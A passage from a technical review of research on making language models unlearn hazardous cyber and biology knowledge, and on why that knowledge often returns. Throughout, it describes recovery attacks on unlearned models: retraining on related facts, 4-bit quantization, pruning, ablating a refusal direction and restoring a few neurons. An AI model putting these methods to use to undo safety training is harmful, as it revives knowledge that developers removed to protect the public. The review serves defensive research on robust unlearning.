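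The second mechanism occurs with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison) and TAR, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning. The model seems to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it in its late layers. The damage extends beyond cybersecurity text. These methods can change the whole network, so the late suppression results from training rather than from a choice by the designers.

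In some of the models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. Inc. Russia reports that changing a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons was enough for partial recovery. An edit can therefore change many weights but depend on only a few of them. Since this worked only in some models, other edits may not depend on so few.

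Late suppression can take forms other than refusal. A small independent study, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, looked for a refusal direction in biology checkpoints made with six methods, including NPO and gradient difference. It found a clean one in only one checkpoint, made with a variant of RMU, where removing the direction lowered the refusal rate from 98% to zero. The other checkpoints may have no single refusal direction to remove, even if they retain the knowledge.

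Shone and Dunlap also suggest that a method that truly removed hazardous knowledge might score worse on current tests. Knowledge about attacks is connected to harmless computing knowledge, so removing the first would damage the second and lower the score. If so, choosing methods by benchmark score favours those that hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

The audit used the models' internal probabilities and neurons, but different prompts can also expose weaknesses that standard tests miss. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) found that standard tests could suggest a model had forgotten specific information, while varied questions and strategic prompts gave different results. The researchers describe a gap between making information look forgotten and making it resistant to recovery.

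### Why one layer can do most of the work

It may seem odd that a method can train every weight and still leave most of the network doing what it did before. A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that a model's score for an answer is

*a* × *b*,

where *a* is how much of the answer an early layer supplies and *b* is how strongly a late layer passes it on. At first *a* = 10 and *b* = 1, so the score is 10. Unlearning lowers the score by gradient steps and stops when it reaches zero.

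A gradient step changes each number in proportion to its effect on the score. Increasing *a* by a small amount raises the score by *b* times that amount, so the gradient for *a* is 1. For the same reason, the gradient for *b* is 10. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives

*a* = 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 9.9

*b* = 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.

The score is now zero and training stops. Both numbers changed, but the early layer still supplies 99% of what it did before. Setting *b* back to 1 gives a score of 9.9. The gradient for *a* is also zero because *b* is zero, so training does not remove what remains in the early layer.

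In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong and colleagues (2024) studied real models and, according to Guo, Wen and colleagues, found that unlearning by fine-tuning modifies only a small subset of layers, mostly in their MLPs. Guo, Wen and colleagues call these cover layers because they mask knowledge that the other layers still hold. They describe these methods as output-level adjustments, which agrees with the late suppression that Shone and Dunlap saw.

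Wide edits may also miss the embedding layer, the table that supplies *h*₀, each token's vector in the residual stream before the first layer. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) propose that knowledge returns partly because existing methods overlook this table. If the vector for a name already carries information about the person, later layers can use it to rebuild the answer. Their method makes precise edits to the embeddings.

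Spreading an edit has a further disadvantage when someone rounds the weights. If *n* weights each change by an amount *d*, the overall size of the change, measured as a distance, is

*d* × √*n*.

LUNAR trains about 45 million of the nearly seven billion weights in Llama2-7B. Spreading a change of the same overall size over the whole model would involve about 150 times as many weights, so each would change by about a twelfth as much (√150 ≈ 12). Smaller changes are more likely to disappear under 4-bit quantization, because the old and new weights are more likely to round to the same value.

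An informal replication, *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, found that rounding the weights to 4 bits brought back suppressed knowledge for several unlearning methods. Magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, also brought it back. The replication was its author's first research project in the field, but the rounding result agrees with the earlier studies of quantization.

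### KUnBR: training blocks without their cover

In the example with *a* and *b*, we can make the early layer change by undoing the change to the late layer and holding that layer fixed. With *b* back at 1, the score is 9.9 again and the gradient for *a* is 1. Training can lower the score only by lowering *a*, and with the same step size it takes 99 steps to reach zero.

Guo, Wen and colleagues built their method, KUnBR, on this idea. Its name stands for Knowledge Density-Guided Unlearning via Blocks Reinsertion, and it has three stages:

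1. A warm-up applies gradient difference to all the model's weights.
2. KUnBR estimates how much of the unwanted knowledge each layer holds, groups neighbouring layers into blocks and selects the blocks with the highest totals.
3. It takes a selected block from the warmed-up model and inserts it at the same position in the original model. It freezes all the other layers, trains the block with gradient difference, and puts it back into the warmed-up model. It then repeats this with the next block.

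The frozen layers in the third stage come from the original model, so they haven't learned to hide the unwanted answer. If the block still supplies that answer, it reaches the output, where the loss can penalize it.

The estimate in the second stage is called knowledge density. For layer *l*, with weights *θ*ₗ, it is

*K*ₗ = average over the forget set of ‖∇ₗ(−log *p*)‖₁.

Here ∇ₗ is the list of gradients for the weights in *θ*ₗ, and the double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of their absolute values. Each layer's share is its *K*ₗ divided by the total for all layers. A block's density is the sum of its layers' shares.

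A large gradient shows that the answer is sensitive to a layer's weights, but not that the layer stores the fact. In the example, *b* had the larger gradient although *a* supplied the answer. Guo, Wen and colleagues faced a version of this problem when the density rose sharply in the last two layers. They assumed that the rise came from producing output, not from storing knowledge, so they left out any block containing those layers.

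They tested KUnBR with Deeb and Roger's design. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy after unlearning and again after retraining on the other group of facts. Without re-insertion, KUnBR is gradient difference on all weights, so the second row repeats the scores from the earlier table.

| Accuracy (%) | WMDP | Years | MMLU | Random Birthdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUnBR | 29.2 → 38.8 | 25.9 → 36.0 | 16.5 → 28.0 | 36.9 → 43.9 |
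| Without re-insertion | 30.5 → 62.4 | 25.9 → 68.3 | 35.0 → 57.6 | 64.9 → 80.2 |
| Without the warm-up | 29.9 → 56.6 | 25.9 → 36.7 | 36.3 → 40.7 | 46.4 → 54.1 |

Re-insertion greatly reduced recovery. On Years, the full method and plain gradient difference both scored 25.9% after unlearning, but retraining raised the full method's score by 10 points and gradient difference's by 42. Testing without retraining would have missed this difference. The warm-up helped a lot on WMDP but hardly at all on Years. The full method took 17 minutes on Years, compared with 20 for gradient difference and 9 for RMU.

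KUnBR's results on Zephyr-7B were more mixed. On Years, accuracy rose only from 25.3% to 28.5%. On WMDP, it rose from 23.6% to 42.7%, which was still the lowest final score of any method. On Random Birthdays, it ended at 47.1%, slightly worse than the 46.5% for gradient difference.

Guo, Wen and colleagues overstate the case for KUnBR in places. They write that it had the smallest rise in accuracy on all four datasets with Llama-3-8B, but on MMLU accuracy rose by 11.5 points with KUnBR and 7.6 with NPO. The error matters little, because NPO's model was too damaged in that run for the smaller rise to count as a success. A more interesting problem is that KUnBR's accuracy on MMLU was 16.5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that reliably avoids the right answers may still contain some information about which answers are right.

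KUnBR generally kept scores for reasoning, factual knowledge and fluency close to those of the better rival methods. But after unlearning the Years dataset, its four general scores are identical to RMU's to the last digit. This looks like a copying error, so the evidence on utility also needs checking.

Two further experiments varied which blocks KUnBR re-inserts and how many. Selecting only blocks near the output barely lowered accuracy on the forget set, and selecting only blocks near the input lowered it slightly. Treating all blocks equally worked better than either, but not as well as selecting by density. That comparison measured forgetting, not recovery, so it can't show which choice resists recovery best.

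The other experiment did measure recovery, on Years. When each block was a single layer, accuracy after retraining was 23.4% with a quarter of the 32 layers re-inserted, 50.0% with half and 29.1% with three-quarters. In the last case, accuracy was 53.8% before retraining, so the model had hardly forgotten anything, and the retraining itself lowered its score. With four large blocks, the same three fractions gave 25.9%, 45.6% and 25.9% after retraining. Guo, Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that KUnBR is robust, since most settings beat the rival methods. The results also show that treating more layers did not steadily reduce recovery, and that one setting's score can be a poor guide to the next.

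## Are many layers the same as many independent obstacles?

If each edited layer is a further obstacle to recovery, KUnBR's uneven results are surprising, because a fifth edit should then always help. Anyone trying to recover the knowledge would have to get past all five. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, and a common picture of it is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where something gets through only if the holes line up. The argument works only if the edited layers have different weaknesses.

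### What independence is worth

Suppose an edit at one layer fails in half of all recovery attempts. If five such edits fail independently, they all fail together in

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.031,

or about 3% of attempts. If a single cause undoes all five, they fail together half the time, and the four extra edits have added nothing.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose a shared cause undoes every edit in 10% of attempts, and in the other 90% each edit fails independently with probability 0.444. Each edit still fails half the time overall, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.444 ≈ 0.5. The table shows how often all the edits fail together.

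| Attempts that succeed (%) | 1 edit | 5 edits | 10 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits fail independently | 50 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Shared cause in 10% of attempts | 50 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| Shared cause in every failure | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When the edits have a rare shared cause of failure, doubling their number from five to ten gains less than two percentage points. A developer would do better to look for that cause than to add a sixth edit.

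Even a 3% chance of success per attempt gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, 22 of them give an even chance of at least one success. Qi and colleagues defeated Representation Noising partly by repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds.

The calculation also assumes that every attempt has to get past every edit. If a model stores a fact redundantly, the edits may block different routes to it, and one open route is enough to recover the fact. With three routes, each blocked by an edit that fails half the time, at least one route opens in 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of attempts. The developer then needs three edits to cover each route once, and more edits to provide any backup.

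### When edits share a direction

If several layers push hidden states in the same direction, as in the earlier example of three stacked edits, ablating that one direction removes all the edits.

Giving each layer its own direction doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three layers each add a vector of length 10, along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and ignore for now how the layers in between react. Together they shift the hidden state for every forget-set prompt by (10, 10, 10). Ablating the first direction leaves a shift of (0, 10, 10), so two edits survive. But the total shift also lies along a single direction. Someone who compares average hidden states before and after unlearning would find that direction, and ablating it once after the last edited layer would remove the whole shift.

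The three edits add up to more than one direction only if their strengths vary from prompt to prompt. If one prompt's hidden state is off by (10, 2, 6) and another's by (3, 9, 6), no single direction accounts for both. A tester with many such prompts may have to remove all three directions, but that is still few out of the hidden state's 4,096. LUNAR's edit at one layer is nearly rank one, so repeating it at *n* layers would give a tester about *n* directions to find.

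The layers between an edit and a later ablation do offer some protection. A disturbed hidden state changes the output of each layer that reads it, and the later ablation can't restore the usual output. Łucki and colleagues recovered the most from RMU by ablating at every layer, so that each layer read a repaired hidden state. If all the edits share a direction, a tester needs to find it only once to ablate it at every layer.

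Edits can also share a trigger. Three edits may write in unrelated directions but all respond to the same keyword, so any prompt or fine-tuning that stops the model from reacting to that keyword disables all three.

### Separate obstacles in the same layers

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* describes an attempt to build obstacles with different triggers. Its layers are stages of training, not layers of the network. The MIT team started from Deeb and Roger's result that retraining on some forgotten facts brings back others. They suspect that ordinary unlearning creates a single inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses answers in a certain context, for the whole forget set. Retraining on any part of the set would then remove the inhibitor and bring everything back.

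Layered Unlearning divides the forget set into parts. With three parts, A, B and C, it has three stages:

1. The model learns to forget A while training continues to preserve B, C and the ordinary retain set.
2. It learns to forget A and B while training preserves C and the retain set.
3. It learns to forget A, B and C while training preserves only the retain set.

During the first stage, the model can't suppress all three parts with one general mechanism, because it still has to answer questions about B and C. It needs an inhibitor that affects only A. The second stage should then add an inhibitor for A and B together, and the third should add one for all three. If so, what comes back depends on which part someone retrains on:

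| Retraining on | Inhibitors removed | Inhibitors left | What should return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, AB, ABC | none | B and C |
| B | AB, ABC | A | C |
| C | ABC | A, AB | neither A nor B |

The team first tried this on toy problems. In one, a transformer with 4,288 weights learned sequences of three tokens, then had to forget how to continue two of those tokens. After ordinary unlearning, retraining on one of the two raised accuracy on the other from about 0.33 to 0.77. After Layered Unlearning, accuracy rose only to 0.52. When the team copied just the attention weights from the layered model into the ordinary one, the ordinary model gained nearly all of the layered model's resistance.

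This transformer has only one layer, so its two kinds of forgetting are separate without being in different layers. The same is nearly true of the experiments on Zephyr-7B with RMU, where every stage targets layer 7 and updates layers 5, 6 and 7.

For these larger experiments, the team split WMDP questions at random into three parts, retrained each unlearned model on one part, and tested it on the other two. Each cell in the table gives two accuracies, the first after retraining on multiple-choice questions and the second after retraining on raw text about the same material. Guessing scores 25%. SimNPO, the NPO variant from Shone and Dunlap's audit, computes its loss from the model's output.

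| Retrained on, tested on | RMU | Layered RMU | SimNPO | Layered SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A | 43 / 50 | 26 / 36 | 52 / 55 | 42 / 47 |
| B, A | 41 / 48 | 31 / 44 | 54 / 52 | 42 / 45 |
| C, B | 39 / 44 | 34 / 42 | 48 / 44 | 45 / 42 |
| A, B | 41 / 45 | 40 / 49 | 47 / 45 | 41 / 35 |
| A, C | 45 / 49 | 50 / 54 | 50 / 54 | 41 / 40 |
| B, C | 46 / 48 | 50 / 54 | 54 / 53 | 40 / 41 |

The predicted one-way barrier appears with RMU. Retraining on a later part recovers less of an earlier one, while C is even easier to recover than under plain RMU. The 26% in the top row makes layered RMU look somewhat better than it is. Before any retraining, the model scored only 15% on A, well below guessing, so it had partly learned to avoid the right answers.

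Retraining on raw text is a harder test for RMU than retraining on questions, perhaps because it restores the model's internal representations more directly. Averaged over the six rows, layered RMU is 4.0 points better than plain RMU after retraining on questions but only 0.8 points better after retraining on text. Layered SimNPO leads plain SimNPO by about nine points in both cases. Layered RMU's average lead after retraining on text is much larger on other data, at 9.5 points on MMLU subjects and 15.3 points on Years, the collection of dated events.

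A control experiment bears on the geometry above. In it, the team gave each part of the forget set its own random target vector instead of one shared vector. These are the averages over the same six pairs on WMDP, after retraining on raw text:

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary unlearning | Three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Shared random vector | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Separate random vectors | 50.8 | 43.3 |

Separate directions gave no protection without the stages, presumably because the same features of the text still triggered all of them. Combining separate directions with stages did best, but the differences are small. The models also differed in training, since the shared-vector RMU model was the released checkpoint and the team trained the other three with their own settings.

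More stages did not give more protection on raw text. With a shared vector and two parts, layered RMU was 2.5 points better than plain RMU. It was 0.8 points better with three parts and 2.4 points worse with four. One difficulty is that the model must learn to distinguish every pair of parts, and there are 3 pairs with three parts, 6 with four and 45 with ten. The team also found the method sensitive to its training settings at each stage.

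These averages don't show that layering better protects the part the model forgets first. With four parts, retraining on the last part brought accuracy on the first to 33% under layered RMU, compared with 47% under plain RMU. A developer could unlearn the most sensitive material first, although someone who already has some of that material can use it to recover the rest.

If this account of inhibitors is right, editing more network layers helps only when the edits respond to different material. Edits to ten layers, trained together on the whole forget set, could still act as a single inhibitor.

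### What the same texts restore at every layer

The retraining data can also be a shared cause. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that relearning easily reverses changes along the dominant components, based on an average of separate measurements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. An edit can therefore change all 32 layers, but mostly along directions that retraining on the same few texts restores.

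The paper explains this with a signal-to-noise argument. Each training step averages the corrections from a batch of *B* texts. Let *s* be the share of the variation along a component that texts on the same topic have in common. The ratio of useful signal to noise along that component is then roughly

√(*B* × *s* / (1 − *s*)).

With 16 texts and *s* = 0.9, the ratio is √(16 × 9) = 12, so the corrections reinforce each other. With *s* = 0.01, the ratio is about 0.4, so they mostly cancel out. Dominant components are like the first case and minor components are like the second, so even long retraining does little to restore the minor ones. The derivation assumes the model is approximately linear, which is reasonable only for small weight changes.

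In the earlier results, part of the advantage of MCU, the paper's remedy, came from a higher score before relearning. A further experiment avoids this by comparing models that had forgotten equally well. There, adding MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR lowered accuracy after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6% in cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% in biology.

MCU also resisted recovery in a test designed against it. The tester had access to the original model and trained the unlearned model's MLP activations back towards their old values on 80% of the forget set. On the remaining 20%, a model unlearned with gradient ascent rose from 25.2% to 58.6% in cybersecurity, slightly above the original model's 57.6%. MLP Breaking with CIR rose from 19.1% to 35.8%, and adding MCU limited the rise to 2.9 points, from 25.8% to 28.7%.

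The benefit carried over to two other models. For example, on Qwen3-8B, cybersecurity accuracy after relearning fell from 41.7% to 36.4%. But the tests are small, since the held-out fifth contains only about 41 of the 203 cybersecurity questions and 29 of the 144 biology questions. The score is the average probability of the right answer, which varies less than a count of correct answers, but a few unusual questions could still shift it by several points.

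On this account, stacking edits across layers helps if it moves more of the change into minor components. There is no particular reason to expect that repeating an ordinary edit at more layers would do this.

### Distance from the original model

Relearning may instead work because the unlearned model is still close to the original. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues tested this in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch for comparison. In one experiment, a classifier had to forget a tenth of its airplane pictures, chosen because they were unusual. Its accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%.

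The team then fine-tuned the classifier on the retain set alone, and its accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%. The model retrained without those pictures stayed at 50%, so the retain set could not have taught the classifier to recognise them. The gap between the two models disappeared when the forgotten pictures were typical, probably because a classifier can recognise an ordinary airplane without having seen that photo.

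Two measurements predicted which unlearning methods would resist this. One was the distance between the original and the unlearned weights. The other was linear mode connectivity, which asks whether the model keeps working along a straight line between the two sets of weights. If *θ*₀ stands for the original weights and *θ*ᵤ for the unlearned ones, the points on this line are

(1 − *t*)*θ*₀ + *tθ*ᵤ, with *t* running from 0 to 1.

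If performance holds up along the whole path between the original and unlearned weights, further training can presumably return the weights to where they started easily. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore added terms to the loss that push the weights away from their starting point. These methods resisted relearning significantly better than methods that act only on outputs or hidden states.

Circuit Breakers, which pushes hidden states for forget-set data away from their old values, was one of the weaker methods. The team applied it at two layers, so it was a small multi-layer edit. They also added TAR, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning, to several unlearning methods, but it did not make them more resistant.

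Distances in separate layers combine like the sides of a right triangle. If five layers each move by 1 unit, the model as a whole moves by

√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2.24.

So the distance account predicts that five full-sized edits will resist relearning better than one. It predicts the same for a single layer that moves by 2.24 units. Dividing one edit among five layers, as MEMIT does, should reduce resistance, because five changes of 0.2 units produce a combined distance of only 0.45, compared with 1 for the undivided edit.

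Distance can't be the whole explanation, however. Swapping two neurons in an MLP, together with their keys and values, changes the weights but leaves the model's answers unchanged. A developer could move the weights a long way with such swaps without removing any knowledge. The largest weight changes in Xu and colleagues' experiments did prevent recovery, but they also destroyed performance on the retain set. It is also unclear how far results from classifiers that forget individual pictures apply to language models that forget a subject.

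### Flatness around the edit

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) focuses on the region around the unlearned model instead of its distance from the original. Relearning changes the weights a little, so forgetting should last longer if it survives every small change. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains for this. Let *F* be the forget loss, *R* the retain loss, *θ* the weights and *δ* a disturbance of size at most *ε*. Training chooses *θ* to minimise

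(the largest value of *F*(*θ* + *δ*)) + *αR*(*θ*).

This method has two opposing parts. One searches for the small change to the weights that would restore the most knowledge, and the other adjusts the weights so that even this change restores little. The model should end up in a flat region of the forget loss.

In an example with two weights, *a* and *b*, let the loss be *F* = 100*a*² + *b*². The loss is zero at *a* = *b* = 0, so forgetting looks perfect. A disturbance of size 0.1 along *b* raises the loss to only 0.01, but the same disturbance along *a* raises it to 1. SAM would favor a solution where the loss rises more gently along *a* too. Adding ten more weights along which the loss rises gently would not help, because the worst disturbance would still go entirely into *a*.

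Editing more layers therefore does not by itself increase flatness, since one layer that is easy to undo can spoil the result for all of them. But independent obstacles would produce flatness. Suppose the score for a forgotten answer is *a* × *b* × *c*, where each factor represents one obstacle and unlearning has set all three to zero. A disturbance of size 0.1 shared equally among the factors raises each to 0.058 and the score to only 0.0002. With a single factor, the same disturbance would raise the score to 0.1.

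Transformers don't fit this example well, because the answer's score is closer to a sum over many routes than to a product of gates.

The MCU experiments also included SAM. The table shows accuracy after relearning, with dashes where the paper has no result for MCU. The original model scored 57.6% in cybersecurity and 64.0% in biology.

| Accuracy after relearning (%) | Cyber: alone | + SAM | + MCU | Biology: alone | + SAM | + MCU |
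|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 57.0 | 57.7 | – | 69.0 | 62.4 | – |
| NPO | 57.1 | 57.7 | – | 66.7 | 61.9 | – |
| RMU | 54.6 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 49.8 | 49.0 | 48.7 |
| RMU + CIR | 50.5 | 49.2 | 43.3 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 47.4 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 48.5 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2 | 28.5 | 31.6 | 29.7 | 31.4 | 26.4 |

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* describes SAM's benefits as limited and MCU's as more reliable. MCU did lower the score in every comparison here, while SAM raised it in three. But SAM reached the lower score in five of the eight cases where both have a result. One of the five is doubtful, because the paper gives identical figures for MLP Breaking with SAM in cybersecurity and on Years, which looks like a copying error. SAM's best biology result with RMU also reduced general knowledge more, with an MMLU score of 57.2%,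 compared with 63.5% for MCU.

The table gives little support to the idea that flatness is enough by itself. On cybersecurity, SAM did not help gradient ascent or NPO, and its lowest score came when it was combined with CIR, which also controls the direction of the weight changes. An appendix to the same paper connects flatness to direction. If the relearning loss has curvature *λ* along some direction and training takes steps of size *η*, each step leaves a fraction 1 − *ηλ* of the unlearning change along that direction. After 50 steps, a direction with *ηλ* = 0.1 keeps about 0.5% of the change and one with *ηλ* = 0.001 keeps about 95%. According to the appendix, CIR works because it puts the change in the flatter directions.

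*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, a later theoretical analysis, finds that SAM keeps a model from memorising noise in ordinary training, but not when it fits the forget set. In the paper's experiments, SAM still outperformed ordinary gradient training and depended less on the retain set.

### The comparison that is missing

None of the work described so far has varied the number of edited layers while keeping the size and rank of the weight change fixed. Layered Unlearning varied the number of training stages but always edited the same three layers. The study of minor components varied the rank of the weight changes, using LoRA at ranks from 8 to 64. At every rank, unlearning mainly changed the dominant components and relearning mainly reversed those changes. But that experiment measured only the components, not how much accuracy relearning restored.

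A fair comparison could start with a change of size 1 and rank 12 in a single layer. The three-layer version would have rank 4 and size 0.58 in each layer, since √(3 × 0.58²) is about 1. The twelve-layer version would have rank 1 and size 0.29 in each. All three models would need to forget equally well before facing the same relearning test.

The distance account predicts that the three would recover about equally. The inhibitor account predicts that spreading the change would make recovery harder only if the layers came to respond to different parts of the forget set. The other two accounts make no firm prediction without further measurements, because spreading a change could also move it into different components or into a flatter region of the loss landscape. An experimenter would need to record which components changed and how flat the region is to avoid misexplaining a difference between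 one layer and twelve.

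## What if the knowledge is kept in one place during training, or never learned?

An experimenter can also keep the edit the same and vary how widely the knowledge is spread. For example, a developer can confine a subject to set-aside weights during training, then delete those weights. If the subject stays gone, its spread through ordinary models is probably why local edits fail. If it returns as quickly as it does in ordinary models, something else must be responsible. The speed of recovery should be compared with how quickly a model that never learned the subject can be taught it.

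In these experiments, the weights set aside for the knowledge are usually a few neurons in each of many layers, so "one place" doesn't mean one layer.

### Never learning the material

Data filtering removes unwanted text before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on hazardous biology when training models with public weights. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than models that went through unlearning after training. But filtering depends on how accurately a classifier finds the unwanted text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous material, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data.

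Shilov and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning a model needs to learn knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and treated biology articles, 3.7% of the text, as the forget set. A weak filter removed only those articles, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model did.

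To recover their knowledge of biology, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology text and the strictly filtered one needed 92 million. Wikipedia had about 137 million tokens of biology to learn from, so recovery took roughly two-thirds as much text. A model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million. Filtered models can therefore still learn biology, but anyone who wants to restore the knowledge has to supply most of it.

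Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using information in its prompt. A model that never learned any virology can still read a virology paper that a user pastes in and answer questions about it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had this weakness, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have it too.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, found a way to train on the unwanted text while controlling which weights learn from it. The model makes its predictions as usual, and only the learning step changes. If *y* is the output of some part of a layer, the method replaces it with

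*m*·*y* + (1 − *m*)·stop(*y*),

where stop(*y*) has the same value as *y* but passes no gradient back. The sum equals *y* for any *m*, so the predictions stay the same. If *m* is 1, the weights that produced *y* learn from the text in the normal way. If *m* is 0, they receive no gradient through *y*.

For unlearning, Cloud and colleagues add neurons to some layers and train the model from scratch, steering chosen tokens of the forget set towards those neurons. They then delete the added neurons and repair the damage with a few steps of training on the retain set.

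They tested this on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, a fifth of the total. After retraining on 64 of these stories, the filtered model had recovered least, and RMU had lost most of its effect. Gradient routing looked better than RMU at first, but it had also made the model worse in general. After a correction for that, the two were equally robust. Combining them worked better than either alone.

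This result casts doubt on the idea that confinement solves the problem. However, this version confines knowledge only loosely, because it acts on chosen tokens at chosen layers and the model's other weights can still learn about trees.

In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on hazardous biology texts by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, so the damage was not limited to biology. They then retrained the model for 32 steps on web text and for up to 20 steps on two of the biology texts. The loss on web text ended 0.03 higher than before the deletion, and the loss on biology ended 0.18 higher. The lasting effect on biology in particular was therefore small, with the model giving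 the right token about 17% less probability than before the deletion.

### Closing the leaks

Shilov and colleagues found two leaks in gradient routing. One is the layers that it leaves unmasked. The other is the down-projection *D*, which turns the neuron activations *x* into the MLP's output *xD*. If *g* is the gradient at that output, the gradient for row *i* of *D* is

*xᵢ*·*g*.

Blocking the gradient that flows back through *x* doesn't change this expression, so the unwanted text continues to train *D*.

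Their method, selective gradient masking, works on the weights instead. It sets aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer. Text labelled as biology runs through the whole network, but the method sets the gradients for all the other weights to zero, so only the reserved weights learn from it. Text confidently labelled as something else runs with the reserved weights switched off. The remaining text, 90% of the non-biology articles, trains all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

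The table shows the results for the Wikipedia models. The compute penalty is the share of training an unfiltered model could skip and still match the edited model. For example, a 99% penalty on biology means an unfiltered model predicts biology equally well after 1% of the training. A negative penalty means the edited model did better than the unfiltered one, because filtering left more room for other text.

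| | Penalty: biology (%) | Penalty: related subjects (%) | Penalty: general knowledge (%) | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 | 350 |
| RMU | – | – | – | 50 |

Shilov and colleagues ran RMU with layer 7 as its target and updated layers 5 to 7, so the last column compares changing three neighbouring layers with deletion from every layer. Deletion was seven times harder to undo. It also held up about as well as weak filtering when they compared it with filtered models that were equally weak on general knowledge, so general damage doesn't explain the result. But early in that fine-tuning, the model with deletion recovered biology knowledge faster than the weakly filtered model, which they take as a sign that some of the removal is superficial.

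Another reason for caution is that the model already had a penalty of 85% on biology before the deletion. The reserved weights were too few, or too isolated, to learn the subject properly, so there was little to remove. In this form, the method is close to filtering. A looser version, with more reserved neurons and with down-projections and embeddings that learn from all text, had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after. That is much better evidence that a model can learn a subject and then lose it, but the relearning test covered only the strict version.

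With nothing else changed, letting biology text train only some of the shared weights (the output matrices of attention and the MLPs) was enough to make the trade-off between forgetting and utility worse than with either filter.

### Turning the spread up and down

The most direct test of spread comes from GRAM, which AE Studio developed with Anthropic. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, wanted one model that could offer virology to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else. They add a small module for each restricted subject to the MLP of every layer. For a hidden state *h*, the output is

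*E*₀(*h*) + *m*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + …,

where *E*₀ is the ordinary MLP, *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the modules, and each *m* is 1 or 0. Setting an *m* to 0 in every layer removes that subject.

Virology text always trains the virology module. It also trains the ordinary weights with a probability that the developer chooses, called the auxiliary spread. At 0, virology text trains only the module, and at 1 it trains the whole active network, as in normal training. The model sometimes processes general text with a random module switched on, so that it works with or without the module.

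Roland and colleagues varied how widely knowledge was spread within a model with 26 million weights, trained on children's stories with four restricted topics. They deleted modules, fine-tuned the model for 75 steps on 128 stories from each deleted topic, and measured the compute ratio. This is the fraction of an ordinary model's training after which the ordinary model performed equally well, so 1 means as good as the fully trained ordinary model. The table also includes filtering and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to assign equal probability to all tokens.

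| Compute ratio | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, spread 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, spread 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GRAM, spread 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even when a topic is filtered out of the training data, a model still scores well above zero on it, because it can learn from other stories most of what it needs to predict a simple one.

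The same kind of deletion leaves far more knowledge of the topic in the model when the ordinary weights have also learned it. At a spread of 1, fine-tuning restores almost all of the deleted knowledge, as it does with MaxEnt. At 0.3, the model behaves like one trained on filtered data. Lower general quality explains part of the difference, but reducing the spread lowers the score on ordinary stories by only 0.07, compared with 0.19 for the score after fine-tuning.

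Fine-tuning added 0.08 or 0.09 at every setting, and the same after filtering. So how widely the knowledge was spread mostly determined how much of it the deletion missed, and had little effect on how fast the model learned afterwards. MaxEnt rose by 0.14, and the extra rise suggests that fine-tuning uncovered hidden knowledge.

The results were similar in models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM matched filtering before and after fine-tuning, while fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. The fine-tuning used about half a million tokens per subject, a little over 1% of the original training text on that subject. Roland and colleagues expect that much more fine-tuning would give models more of the knowledge, even filtered models.

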